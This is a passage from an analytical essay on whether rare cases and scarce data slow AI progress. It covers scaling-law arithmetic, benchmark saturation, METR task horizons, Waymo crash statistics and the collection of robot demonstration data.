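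Retrieval works only if the fact is written down somewhere the system can search. *Salient Knowledge Pathways* (2026) tested a retrieval system on questions about pictures. The system answered 74% of questions correctly when the subject's Wikipedia page had more than 10,000 views a month, and 41% when the page had fewer than 100. Among 1,200 failures, the subject was missing from the collection in 26%, and in another 12% it was there but the search missed it.

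A user can also put examples in the prompt. A factory might show a model three photographs of a new defect and ask whether a fourth shows the same thing. This can work without retraining, even if the defect is absent from the training data, as long as the model can pick out the features that matter. A single feature can help a lot. Min and colleagues took pictures that models identified only some of the time and inserted a distinctive detail into the model's reasoning, such as the keys that identify Saint Peter in a painting. Accuracy rose by 13 points, compared with 2 points when they inserted a general description of the picture instead.

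Shared structure is the most serious problem for the fourth premise, because a case can be rare even though all its parts are common. A thousand kinds of object form about 500,000 pairs, and a model that understands each object separately does not need examples of every pair. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested CLIP on combinations of objects that had never appeared together in its training data. CLIP found the picture that matched a caption about as often for these combinations as for familiar ones. Its success depended on how common the individual objects were, so it still did worse when one of them was rare.

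In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained models on artificial pictures that combined two features, such as colour and shape. They held back some of the combinations to test what kind of data helps models handle new ones. More pictures of the same combinations did not help, but a greater variety of features and combinations did.

Uselis and colleagues also proved that seeing two combinations for each colour and each shape can be enough for a model to handle the rest, if it represents every picture as the sum of a part for its colour and a part for its shape. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, a developer would need 200 of the 10,000 combinations. CLIP and other large models had only some of this structure, and they did better than chance on new combinations but made mistakes.

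Shared structure can also change the shape of the learning curve. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data built from several hidden levels of rules. A learner that works out the first level can use it to find the others, so its error follows an S-shaped curve rather than the slow power law of Hutter's memorising learner.

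Some rare concepts have no common visual features for a model to learn. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) notes that a black shoe and a black horse are roughly the same colour, but a scene before a game looks very different from a scene before an exam. People also rarely mention in captions that one event comes before or after another. Only about 0.2% of the data can teach a model about time, while the word "black" appears in 3.2% of captions in LAION, a large public collection of web images. Collecting more web captions of the same kind wouldn't change those proportions, so a developer would have to find or commission captions that describe what happens before and after.

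## Whether the last twenty percent is the hardest

According to this argument, the last gains in performance will come slowly. People often say that the last 20% is the hardest, but this rule of thumb combines three separate claims: that each equal cut in error needs more data than the one before, that test scores flatten as they approach 100%, and that most of the work lies in turning a system that is usually right into one that people can depend on.

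### What each cut in error costs

In the scaling law, the error from limited data is proportional to 1/D^b, so dividing that error by k takes k^(1/b) times as much data. Suppose a system gets 80% of cases right, and its mistakes fall with data at the same rate. The table shows how much data it would need for higher accuracy, as a multiple of what it has used. Hoffmann and colleagues published the exponent of 0.28, and Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gave 0.37.

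| Accuracy | Data needed, exponent 0.28 | Data needed, exponent 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 12 | 6.5 |
| 95% | 140 | 42 |
| 98% | 3,700 | 500 |
| 99% | 44,000 | 3,300 |

With the published exponent, raising accuracy from 80% to 90% takes new data equal to 11 times the original dataset, and going from 90% to 95% takes almost 130 times the original. Even with the refitted exponent, going from 80% to 98%, a tenfold cut in mistakes, takes 500 times the data. For a model trained on 36 trillion tokens, like Qwen3, that is 18 quadrillion tokens, or 60 times the usable stock of public text. If tasks followed this curve, developers would run out of text long before they reached 98%.

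Mistakes on a task can fall much faster or slower than the next-token loss that the scaling law predicts. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a 55% chance of being the capital of Australia and "Canberra" 45%. If it always gives its most likely answer, it is always wrong. A little more training might swap the two figures. The loss on that word would fall only from 0.80 to 0.60, but the model would always be right. Loss is also an average over every token, including many that don't matter to any task, such as the choice between "big" and "large". Under the published law, Chinchilla's loss is about 3% lower than Gopher's, yet Chinchilla made 19% fewer mistakes on the MMLU exam questions.

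The table is most relevant where each item needs its own examples, as with the rare facts and concepts in the previous section. Even in those cases, a developer can reduce mistakes without new data, for example by letting the model reason before it answers.

### Benchmark scores near the top

A percentage score must eventually flatten because it cannot pass 100%, so the speed at which the remaining mistakes disappear is a more useful measure. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples and applies it to a new case. In *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025), Chollet and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

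The share of puzzles that the best of these models got wrong therefore fell 23-fold in 18 months. Under the two exponents in the table, a drop that large would have required about 5,000 or 74,000 times as much data, but at their long-run rate, training datasets grow only about sevenfold in 18 months. Growth in the total volume of pretraining data can't explain the improvement, although developers may have trained on puzzles like these, which a token count would not show.

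ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that when the test launched in March 2026, people could solve all of the environments and leading models scored under 1%. In the November figures that Mowshowitz quotes, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The last 30 points depended on the test setup rather than more training data.

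Progress in image recognition has been less even. Average scores on Luo and colleagues' full set of unusual concepts were flat from 2022 to 2025, which looks like a plateau, at least for CLIP-type models.

Some plateaus come from mistakes in the test. If 5% of a test's official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. A model that is wrong 5% of the time scores about 90%, and halving its true error raises the score by about two and a half points. Where experts disagree, the highest achievable score can be much lower. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which human experts agreed only 71% of the time on a set of professional tasks. The firm's quality screen also flagged nearly half the tasks in a popular coding test as broken.

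Training aimed at a test can raise the score without a matching gain in skill. The risk is greater when the test has few questions. *How to game the METR plot* makes this criticism of the best-known measure of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools. In 2025, the leading models' results depended heavily on 14 tasks, whose topics were public. A developer could train for those topics without meaning to affect the result.

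High scores also prompt researchers to write harder tests. SemiAnalysis released one called GDPx in November 2026, with realistic assignments in 11 fields and a default limit of eight hours for each. The best model completed 12%. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that the full difficulty of some problems becomes clear only as people solve the easier parts, so estimates of the remaining work tend to grow along the way. The essay's forecast that human-level AI was decades away now looks too slow, but the point about estimates still applies. A model that scores 80% on a test may be much further than 20% from doing the job the test was meant to represent.

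### The march of nines

The best-known version of the claim about dependability comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led work on self-driving cars at Tesla from 2017 to 2022. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he described a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Karpathy said each new nine takes about the same amount of work as the one before.

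How much of the work comes after 80% then depends on the target. Getting from nothing to 80% divides the error by five. Dividing it by five again takes the same amount of work and brings the system to 96%. So at 80%, slightly more than half the work is done if the target is 95%, but more than three-quarters remains if the target is 99.9%.

This rule is much less pessimistic than the table above, in which each nine multiplies the data needed by 500 or more. The two are consistent only if developers keep expanding their data exponentially. At the long-run rate of 3.7-fold a year, a 500-fold increase takes almost five years, and a 3,700-fold increase takes just over six. Engineers can do better by finding and fixing particular failures, much as targeted collection works better than random sampling for rare cases.

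Karpathy's rule comes from experience in one industry, and he applied it mainly to work where failure has serious consequences, including production software. Patel objected that engineers had spent much of those years on basic perception and common sense, which today's models already have. Karpathy partly agreed but thought current models still had many gaps.

A system that can do only 80% of the work can also be useful if people do the rest. Karpathy expects AI to handle about 80% of the volume in jobs such as call-centre work and pass the other 20% to human staff. This depends on the system recognising which calls it can't handle.

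Long tasks require higher reliability at each step because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and any error ruins the task, it completes a 100-step task 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it needs about 99.99% per step. An agent that checks its work can be less reliable at each step, since catching and correcting nine errors out of ten has the same effect as making a tenth as many.

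### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how agents' success rates change with the length of a task. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times human experts on self-contained tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then has agents try the same tasks and fits a curve to their success rates. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long the agent works, since agents usually finish them several times faster than people.

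*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's o3 could complete tasks that take a person about 110 minutes, and found that this time horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

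The horizons at 80% success are much shorter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula for any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is a little over an hour. Taking it as 70 minutes gives a β of about 0.6. The table compares this curve with a simpler model in which the agent has the same chance of ruining the task in every minute of human work. The delays are how long it would take for later models to do 12-hour tasks at each success rate if every horizon doubled every four months.

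| Success rate | METR's curve | Delay | Constant failure rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | none | 12 hours | none |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 13 months | 3.9 hours | 7 months |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 21 months | 1.8 hours | 11 months |
| 99% | 20 seconds | 45 months | 10 minutes | 24 months |

On these figures, going from 50% to 80% reliability takes about a year, a small part of the time since 2019. Reaching 99% might take two to four years. The claim that most of the work goes into reliability is therefore too strong for ordinary software tasks at 80%, but more plausible for jobs that need 99.9% or higher.

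The bottom row is an extrapolation and could be badly wrong. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The curve is sensitive to odd failures on easy tasks. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results with perfect scores on everything under 15 minutes, the estimated 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours, while the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine because the curve could now be steeper. Much of the measured gap between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore comes from failures on tasks that should be trivial, rather than from errors accumulating over long ones.

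The headline figures are uncertain too. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) took people eight hours or longer. Excluding the public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and METR thinks the high scores on them were genuine.

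Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, argues that 50% success is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he says that nobody has data at 95% or 99%, and that a graph of 50% success does not address reliability at all. He is right about the missing data, but METR has found that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown at very similar rates at 50% and 80% success, so reliability on tasks of a fixed length has also been improving.

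### Agents' reliability at work

Real jobs are less tidy than METR's tasks, and agents do much worse on them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's caveat that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks the researchers handed over.

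On most of this work, these agents still fail more often than they succeed, so they have not reached the last 20%. They come closest in monitoring training runs, where they succeed 79% of the time, compared with 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, and notes that seemingly finished work can need substantial correction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that in OpenAI's earlier data, from January to July, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

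Completion rates fall more slowly with task length than compounding errors would predict. If agents complete 46% of tasks at one length and errors build up at a steady rate, they should complete about 21% at twice that length (0.46²), but they completed 35%. Researchers may be choosing easier long tasks to delegate, but the kind of work clearly matters as well as the number of steps.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data to estimate the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. The estimates are about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, compared with four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on METR's chart. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Some of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing newcomers to a project, and an expert who knows the project can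 be up to ten times faster. Naam's estimates of where newer models would fall on METR's scale put the gap at 33-fold for OpenAI and 41-fold for Google. Dividing by ten to account for the experts' speed still leaves a three- or fourfold difference.

### Missing skills and inconsistent ones

More data would help with only some of these failures. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the length at which the model succeeds about half the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and got mixed results on the rest.

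Missing training data is a plausible cause when a model fails a task every time, although the model may instead lack a tool or some information about the task. It is a less likely cause when results are mixed, since the model has already shown that it can do the task. If the model succeeds half the time on tasks with mixed results, and a reliable check can identify correct results, three attempts would produce one 87.5% of the time with no new training data. Overall success would rise from 50% to 62.5%, and most of the remaining failures would be on tasks the model always fails.

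Some failures come from the setting in which the model works. In one GDPx finance task, a model must find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files from a fictional company takeover, and nearly every model scored zero in finance. The model has all the files, so the difficulty is at least partly in finding and connecting the facts. In cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks, safety filters lowered some models' scores, and more training data would not change that.

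Training is harder on tasks that can't be scored automatically. Developers have made rapid progress in coding and mathematics by letting models practise on problems with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also tested models on work that requires judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model can produce as many draft evaluations as a developer will pay for, but to learn from them it needs a reliable assessment of each one, which for now takes an expert's time.

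## Data that must be collected in the physical world

A model can attempt a coding problem thousands of times in an afternoon, and a failed attempt does almost no harm. But cars and robots gather physical experience only in real time, and their mistakes can hurt people. If rare cases and the difficulty of collecting data hold AI back anywhere, they should do so in driving and robotics, and self-driving cars are the longest-running test of this.

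### How a self-driving system gets its data

Developers of self-driving cars start with a fleet of cars that record data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They then have to identify and label the objects in the recordings. A three-dimensional label gives the position, size and direction of a car, cyclist or pedestrian, and links it to the same object in the next frame.

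Nobody could label all of this driving data by hand. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has published a study based on 447,000 hours of driving. At ten frames a second, that is 16 billion frames. Drawing a two-dimensional box around just one object per frame, at 8 seconds a box, would take 36 million hours, and most streets have far more than one object in view. Developers therefore have people label a small part of the data and train a program to label the rest. That program can do better than the one in the car because it can also use later frames. If a van hides half of a cyclist who comes into full view two seconds later, the program can use the later frames to complete the earlier label.

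People don't have to label the correct answer when a model learns to predict what happens next, because the recording already contains it, just as a sentence contains its next word. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, the Waymo study, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict the movements of eight road users over the next 11 seconds from the previous 5. The third premise is therefore only partly right about driving. People do have to label some of the objects, and they have to do the driving, since the dataset contained only miles driven by humans.

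Most driving is uneventful, so developers search their recordings for unusual moments, such as hard braking or a manoeuvre the current model failed to predict. Baniodeh and colleagues filtered out duplicates and dull stretches, and kept a mix that included construction zones, road closures and emergency vehicles. They also searched for interesting, varied scenes for a separate test set.

A recording shows only what happened after the human driver's choice. If the model brakes earlier than the driver did, the car behind should react, but its recorded movements stay the same. Developers use simulation to fill this gap. In Waymo's simulator, some road users repeat their recorded movements, while others are models trained to imitate real road users, and these can respond to what the car does.

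### Why rare events dominate safety

Waymo estimates that human drivers have a serious-injury crash about once every 4.8 million miles in the areas where it publishes comparisons. The 447,000 hours in its study cover 5.6 million miles, so at the human rate they would include about one such crash. Serious crashes are too rare for developers to collect thousands of examples, so to learn how to prevent them, developers have to rely on near misses, simulation and whatever the dangerous cases have in common with ordinary driving.

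The same rarity makes safety hard to demonstrate. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it was no deadlier than people. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If F is the chance of a fatal failure in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)^n. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below F, a developer needs this chance to be no more than 5%, which gives:

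n = ln(1 − 0.95)/ln(1 − F)

To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so the same test for injuries would take only about 4 million miles.

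Measuring the death rate precisely takes much longer. To estimate it to within 20%, a developer would have to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)^2. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. A safer fleet would need even more miles, because deaths would be rarer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish that cars are safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

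By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, just under the 275 million in the calculation. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. One death raises the minimum to about 435 million miles. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes. At the rate Waymo gave in March 2026, over 4 million miles a week, the fleet would pass 435 million within a year but would take about 40 years to reach 8.8 billion.

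### Failed forecasts and slow feedback

Ramani and Wang took their count of failed self-driving predictions from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023). The list includes a 1940 book that expected self-driving cars by 1960 and eight forecasts by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed that some forecasters meant cars that were widespread or on sale. They acknowledge that a few predictions might count as correct if test programmes and pilot taxi services were enough.

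Slow and expensive feedback has been blamed for much of the delay in developing self-driving cars. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing 44 million games in nine hours, with a simple rule to determine who had won each one. Self-driving car companies, by contrast, had to spend billions of dollars and many years running fleets to collect their training data.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument in a case study summarised by Transformer. They argue that self-driving followed a path like AlphaZero's but took decades instead of hours, because safety and practical concerns limited how fast each round of learning could go. A car has to be fairly safe before a company can put it in traffic, but the company needs experience in traffic to make it safer. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan applies this to AI in general and says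 that learning from the internet is over and AI now has to learn by doing. Prospect reports that Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform most fields, partly because of the unusual situations that delayed self-driving.

This history is good evidence that rare cases can delay a technology by many years, but weaker evidence about when the delay will end. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that Waymo had worked for 14 years without reaching human-level performance, and they doubted that AI drivers would match people on both quality and cost even by 2043. By 2026, the evidence weighed against their doubts about quality, at least within Waymo's service areas.

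### Waymo's crash record

Waymo was running more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities by autumn 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September, although the cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger.

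Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance, in the same parts of the same cities. The figures count every crash that injured anyone, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
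| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |
| All crashes with injuries | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

The totals for crashes with serious or fatal injuries were about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. The improvement was smallest for rear-end crashes, which include those where another driver hits a Waymo car from behind.

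The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, independently reached a similar result. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, over about 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic adds that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, but that Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

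Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that Waymo compares new cars full of expensive sensors with an average that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They say the figures mainly show that automatic emergency braking works. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles partly answers this objection. It found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021, so newer cars explain little of the difference, though distracted and drunk drivers may explain more. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall totals give too little weight to odd failures, traffic jams and minor incidents. David Harkey, who heads the IIHS, says current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

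Waymo also reduces the number of rare cases its cars meet by choosing where they drive. The comparison with human drivers excludes freeways and covers cities that get little snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars use only roads that have been mapped in advance, and that a car can ask a remote worker for information when it meets something uncommon. Waymo has therefore shown that a developer can do better than human drivers on injuries without first covering every rare case, provided it can restrict the service and get help from people, but not that the same system could drive anywhere. Rare cases can still interrupt the service. In May 2026 the company paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how the cars handled construction sites, although federal records showed no Waymo crashes in Phoenix linked to freeway construction.

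### Scaling laws for driving

Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 driving models with up to 118 million parameters and found that prediction error fell as a power law of training compute, as it does for language models. For each hundredfold increase in compute, the best model size grew about 18-fold and the best dataset size about 8-fold. But the best driving models were about 50 times smaller than the best language models trained with the same compute, so they needed far more data for their size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that much of this data is needed to capture less common kinds of driving, because most examples show cars doing something simple like going straight. Driving may also require less stored knowledge than language.

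Lower prediction error also meant better driving in simulation. The test counted a failure when the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as computing increased, but Baniodeh and colleagues warn that the range they tested was too narrow to establish a law. The curves also flattened towards a minimum, which could reflect a true limit on how predictable traffic is or a limited dataset whose examples overlap.

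One experiment suggests that recordings of other road users may be a cheaper source of driving data. Baniodeh and colleagues trained models only on the other road users that Waymo's sensors had recorded, then tested them on the movements of the Waymo car itself. Ten observed miles were as useful as two or three miles of demonstrations by Waymo's drivers. That ratio is favorable because a car in city traffic can observe many others at once. However, all the recordings came from Waymo's cars, so the observed traffic was on the same streets as the test, and recordings from elsewhere might be less useful.

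### A teenager's 20 hours

A teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data, even counting the teenager's 16 years of physical experience as training data.

The published figures only partly support the comparison. Waymo's 447,000 hours are about 22,000 times the teenager's 20. But a 16-year-old has been awake for roughly 93,000 hours, and the dataset is less than five times that. Patel's ratio would require something like 100 million hours or more. The companies may have used far more data than this study used, but on the study's figures, most of the gap disappears if the teenager's earlier experience is counted. How much of it should count is debatable, since few of a child's waking hours involve traffic.

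Patel uses the example to show how inefficiently current systems learn, while Transformer cites it as a reason for optimism, because it proves that a much better way of learning exists.

Patel's own point about spreading the cost of training applies here too, because a company can copy one trained system into every car. Spread over 4,000 cars, 447,000 hours is about 112 hours per car, and over 22,000 cars it would be about 20, the same as for the teenager. Low sample efficiency therefore matters less as the fleet grows, as long as the cars keep meeting conditions like those in the data. It matters more when a company wants its cars to drive in snow or on a new kind of road, which a person might adapt to after an hour or two.

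### How people teach robots

Training data is harder to collect for robots than for self-driving cars, because people already drive cars that can carry sensors, but they don't ordinarily use robot arms for chores such as washing dishes. The main way to collect robot data is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot with a second pair of robot arms, a headset or a wearable device while a computer records the camera images and the commands. Each completed attempt is called a demonstration. A model learns from these demonstrations to produce the commands from the images.

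Patel says a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm or humanoid within hours. If the machines can do useful work under human control, their motors and joints can't be the only obstacle. Patel blames the way the models learn, since millions of hours of demonstrations have not yet produced robots that can handle complex, open-ended tasks. The company Generalist said in November 2025 that it had 270,000 hours of manipulation data and was adding 10,000 hours a week.

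Text is still far more plentiful. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 29 trillion words, which would take a person almost 2 billion hours to read at 250 words a minute. If "millions" of hours means 2 million, language models have about a thousand times more data. The comparison is crude, since an hour of reading and an hour of folding towels don't teach the same amount, but it helps estimate the cost of catching up. If an operator and a robot together cost $40 an hour, a million hours of demonstrations would cost $40 million, which a large company can easily afford, while 2 billion hours would cost $80 billion.

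A single task can require very little data. *OpenHLM* (2026) tested a humanoid robot on four tasks that combined walking and handling objects. Success rose most between 10 and 20 demonstrations per task and reached roughly 90% at 40. Collecting those 40 demonstrations took a skilled operator about an hour and a half. At that rate, a thousand tasks would take about 1,500 hours. But a home or factory contains many more variations than a test does, and a 90% success rate still means one failure in every ten attempts.

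Some devices let people record demonstrations without a robot. *FOMI* (2026) compares this method with teleoperation on tasks that involve a lot of contact with objects, using π0.5, a general robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. People recorded 17.8 demonstrations in ten minutes without the robot and 8.4 with teleoperation. After training on 25 demonstrations per task, the model succeeded 42% of the time with robot-free demonstrations and 70.5% of the time with teleoperated ones. With 100 robot-free demonstrations, it succeeded 78.4% of the time.

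In half an hour, robot-free collection yields about 50 demonstrations, twice as many as teleoperation, but leads to a lower success rate (59% versus 70.5%). *SuperSuit* (2026) found a smaller difference for stacking crates. Collecting 410 demonstrations, all but 10 of them robot-free, took about 13 hours and led to 13 successes in 20 attempts. Collecting the same number by teleoperation took 31 hours and led to 15. In 13 hours, teleoperation would have produced about 170 demonstrations, and probably 8 to 12 successes. So robot-free collection mainly reduces the need for robots rather than for human labour. The mixed set needed a robot for less than an hour, so a company could send recording devices to thousands of people without building thousands of robots.

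### Scaling laws for robots

Researchers have measured scaling laws for robots, though each covers only a few tasks. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) reports that on three tasks, including inserting a peg and stacking blocks, the failure rate fell as a power law in the number of demonstrations. It also gives a law for how the number of demonstrations, N, depends on the precision of the task:

log N = u + v/(P − c)

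P is the margin of error that the task allows, and c is the finest precision the system can reach however much data it has. The constants u and v come from fitting the law to the results. To take invented numbers that follow the law, a robot that needs 100 demonstrations when P is 2 millimetres above c would need 1,000 at 1 millimetre above and 100,000 at half a millimetre. When P is close to c, a better camera or arm that lowers c would help much more than further demonstrations. Computer programs supplied the demonstrations for these tasks, and human demonstrations, which are less consistent, might give different constants.

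More demonstrations can also stop helping when they don't cover the situations in which the robot fails. In *Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (2026), a two-armed robot learned to fold clothes. It succeeded 34% of the time after training on 30 hours of demonstrations, 84% after 120 hours and 82% after 160. The remaining failures began in situations that the expert demonstrations did not contain. An expert seldom lets a sleeve slip under the shirt, so the recordings seldom show how to get it out. When the robot makes this kind of mistake, it has nothing to imitate. The remedy is to let the robot try and have a person take over when it goes wrong. The robot's mistakes then show the developer which examples are missing.

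Training robots on a wider variety of objects can matter more than collecting more demonstrations. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) trained robots to throw away rubbish and fetch drinks, using between 1 and 16 different objects. Performance rose with the number of objects, though each additional object helped less than the last. In the rubbish task, halving the number of demonstrations per object clearly hurt performance with 4 objects but made almost no difference with 16.

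### Filming people at work

A person wearing a head camera can record ordinary work with no robot and little extra effort. Unlike most internet video, the footage shows hands and objects from close to the worker's viewpoint. But it contains no robot commands or force measurements, and human hands move differently from a robot's.

*EgoScale* (2026) provides the best evidence that such footage helps anyway. Its models first learned to predict people's actions from 1,000 to 20,000 hours of first-person recordings, and were then trained further for a real robot. As the hours increased, error on human actions fell predictably and the robot completed more of its tasks, with no sign of levelling off at 20,000 hours. That weakens the third premise, because the largest part of the data came from people using their own hands rather than operating robots. However, the robot still needed some training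 of its own, and a trend over a 20-fold range is weak evidence of what would happen at a million hours.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained on more than a million hours of internet video, needed even less robot data. Assran and colleagues trained a version of it on less than 62 hours of robot arm recordings, without task labels. That is more than 16,000 hours of video for each hour of robot data. They then used it to control arms in two laboratories that were not in the training data, where it picked up unfamiliar objects and put them in the right place 65% to 80% of the time. These movements are much simpler than folding a shirt.

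### Learned simulators

That version of V-JEPA 2 is a simple learned simulator, or world model. Given the current scene and a possible arm movement, it predicts a numerical summary of the resulting scene. To choose a movement without physically trying each one, the robot compares the predicted results of many movements with a picture of the goal. It makes the movement whose predicted result is closest, then repeats the process.

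In an ordinary simulator, engineers write the physical rules by hand. This works well for rigid objects such as boxes, but cloth, food and liquids are much harder to describe. A learned simulator gets its rules from recordings, so it can cover anything that people have filmed often enough. Developers can also let a robot model make thousands of attempts at a task in the simulator, then train it on the successful ones. However, small errors build up over a long simulated task, and the model may learn to exploit them, for example by gripping a cup in a way that would fail with a real cup.

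The objection that models need real data before they can simulate messy settings is stronger for robots than for cars. Waymo can start with millions of miles of recorded traffic and vary the recordings by moving a pedestrian or making another car brake late. A robotics company that wants to simulate a blocked drain or a jammed printer has few recordings, so it has to send someone to make more.

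## Paying experts for training data

Office work leaves similar gaps. A finished contract may end up on the web, but the clauses a lawyer rejected, and the reasons for rejecting them, seldom do. AI developers pay lawyers, doctors, engineers and other professionals to supply the missing material, and use it in post-training.

### What the experts produce

The work has become more skilled. 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, describes early contractors who sorted spam or marked stop signs in photographs. Later ones picked the best of several answers from a model. Now people with doctorates or mathematics olympiad medals write step-by-step solutions and set the criteria for grading them.

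The marking criteria form a rubric, a list of conditions that a good answer must meet. A program or another model can use it to score answers the expert has never seen. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on pay in the industry, reports that experts also write medical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answers.

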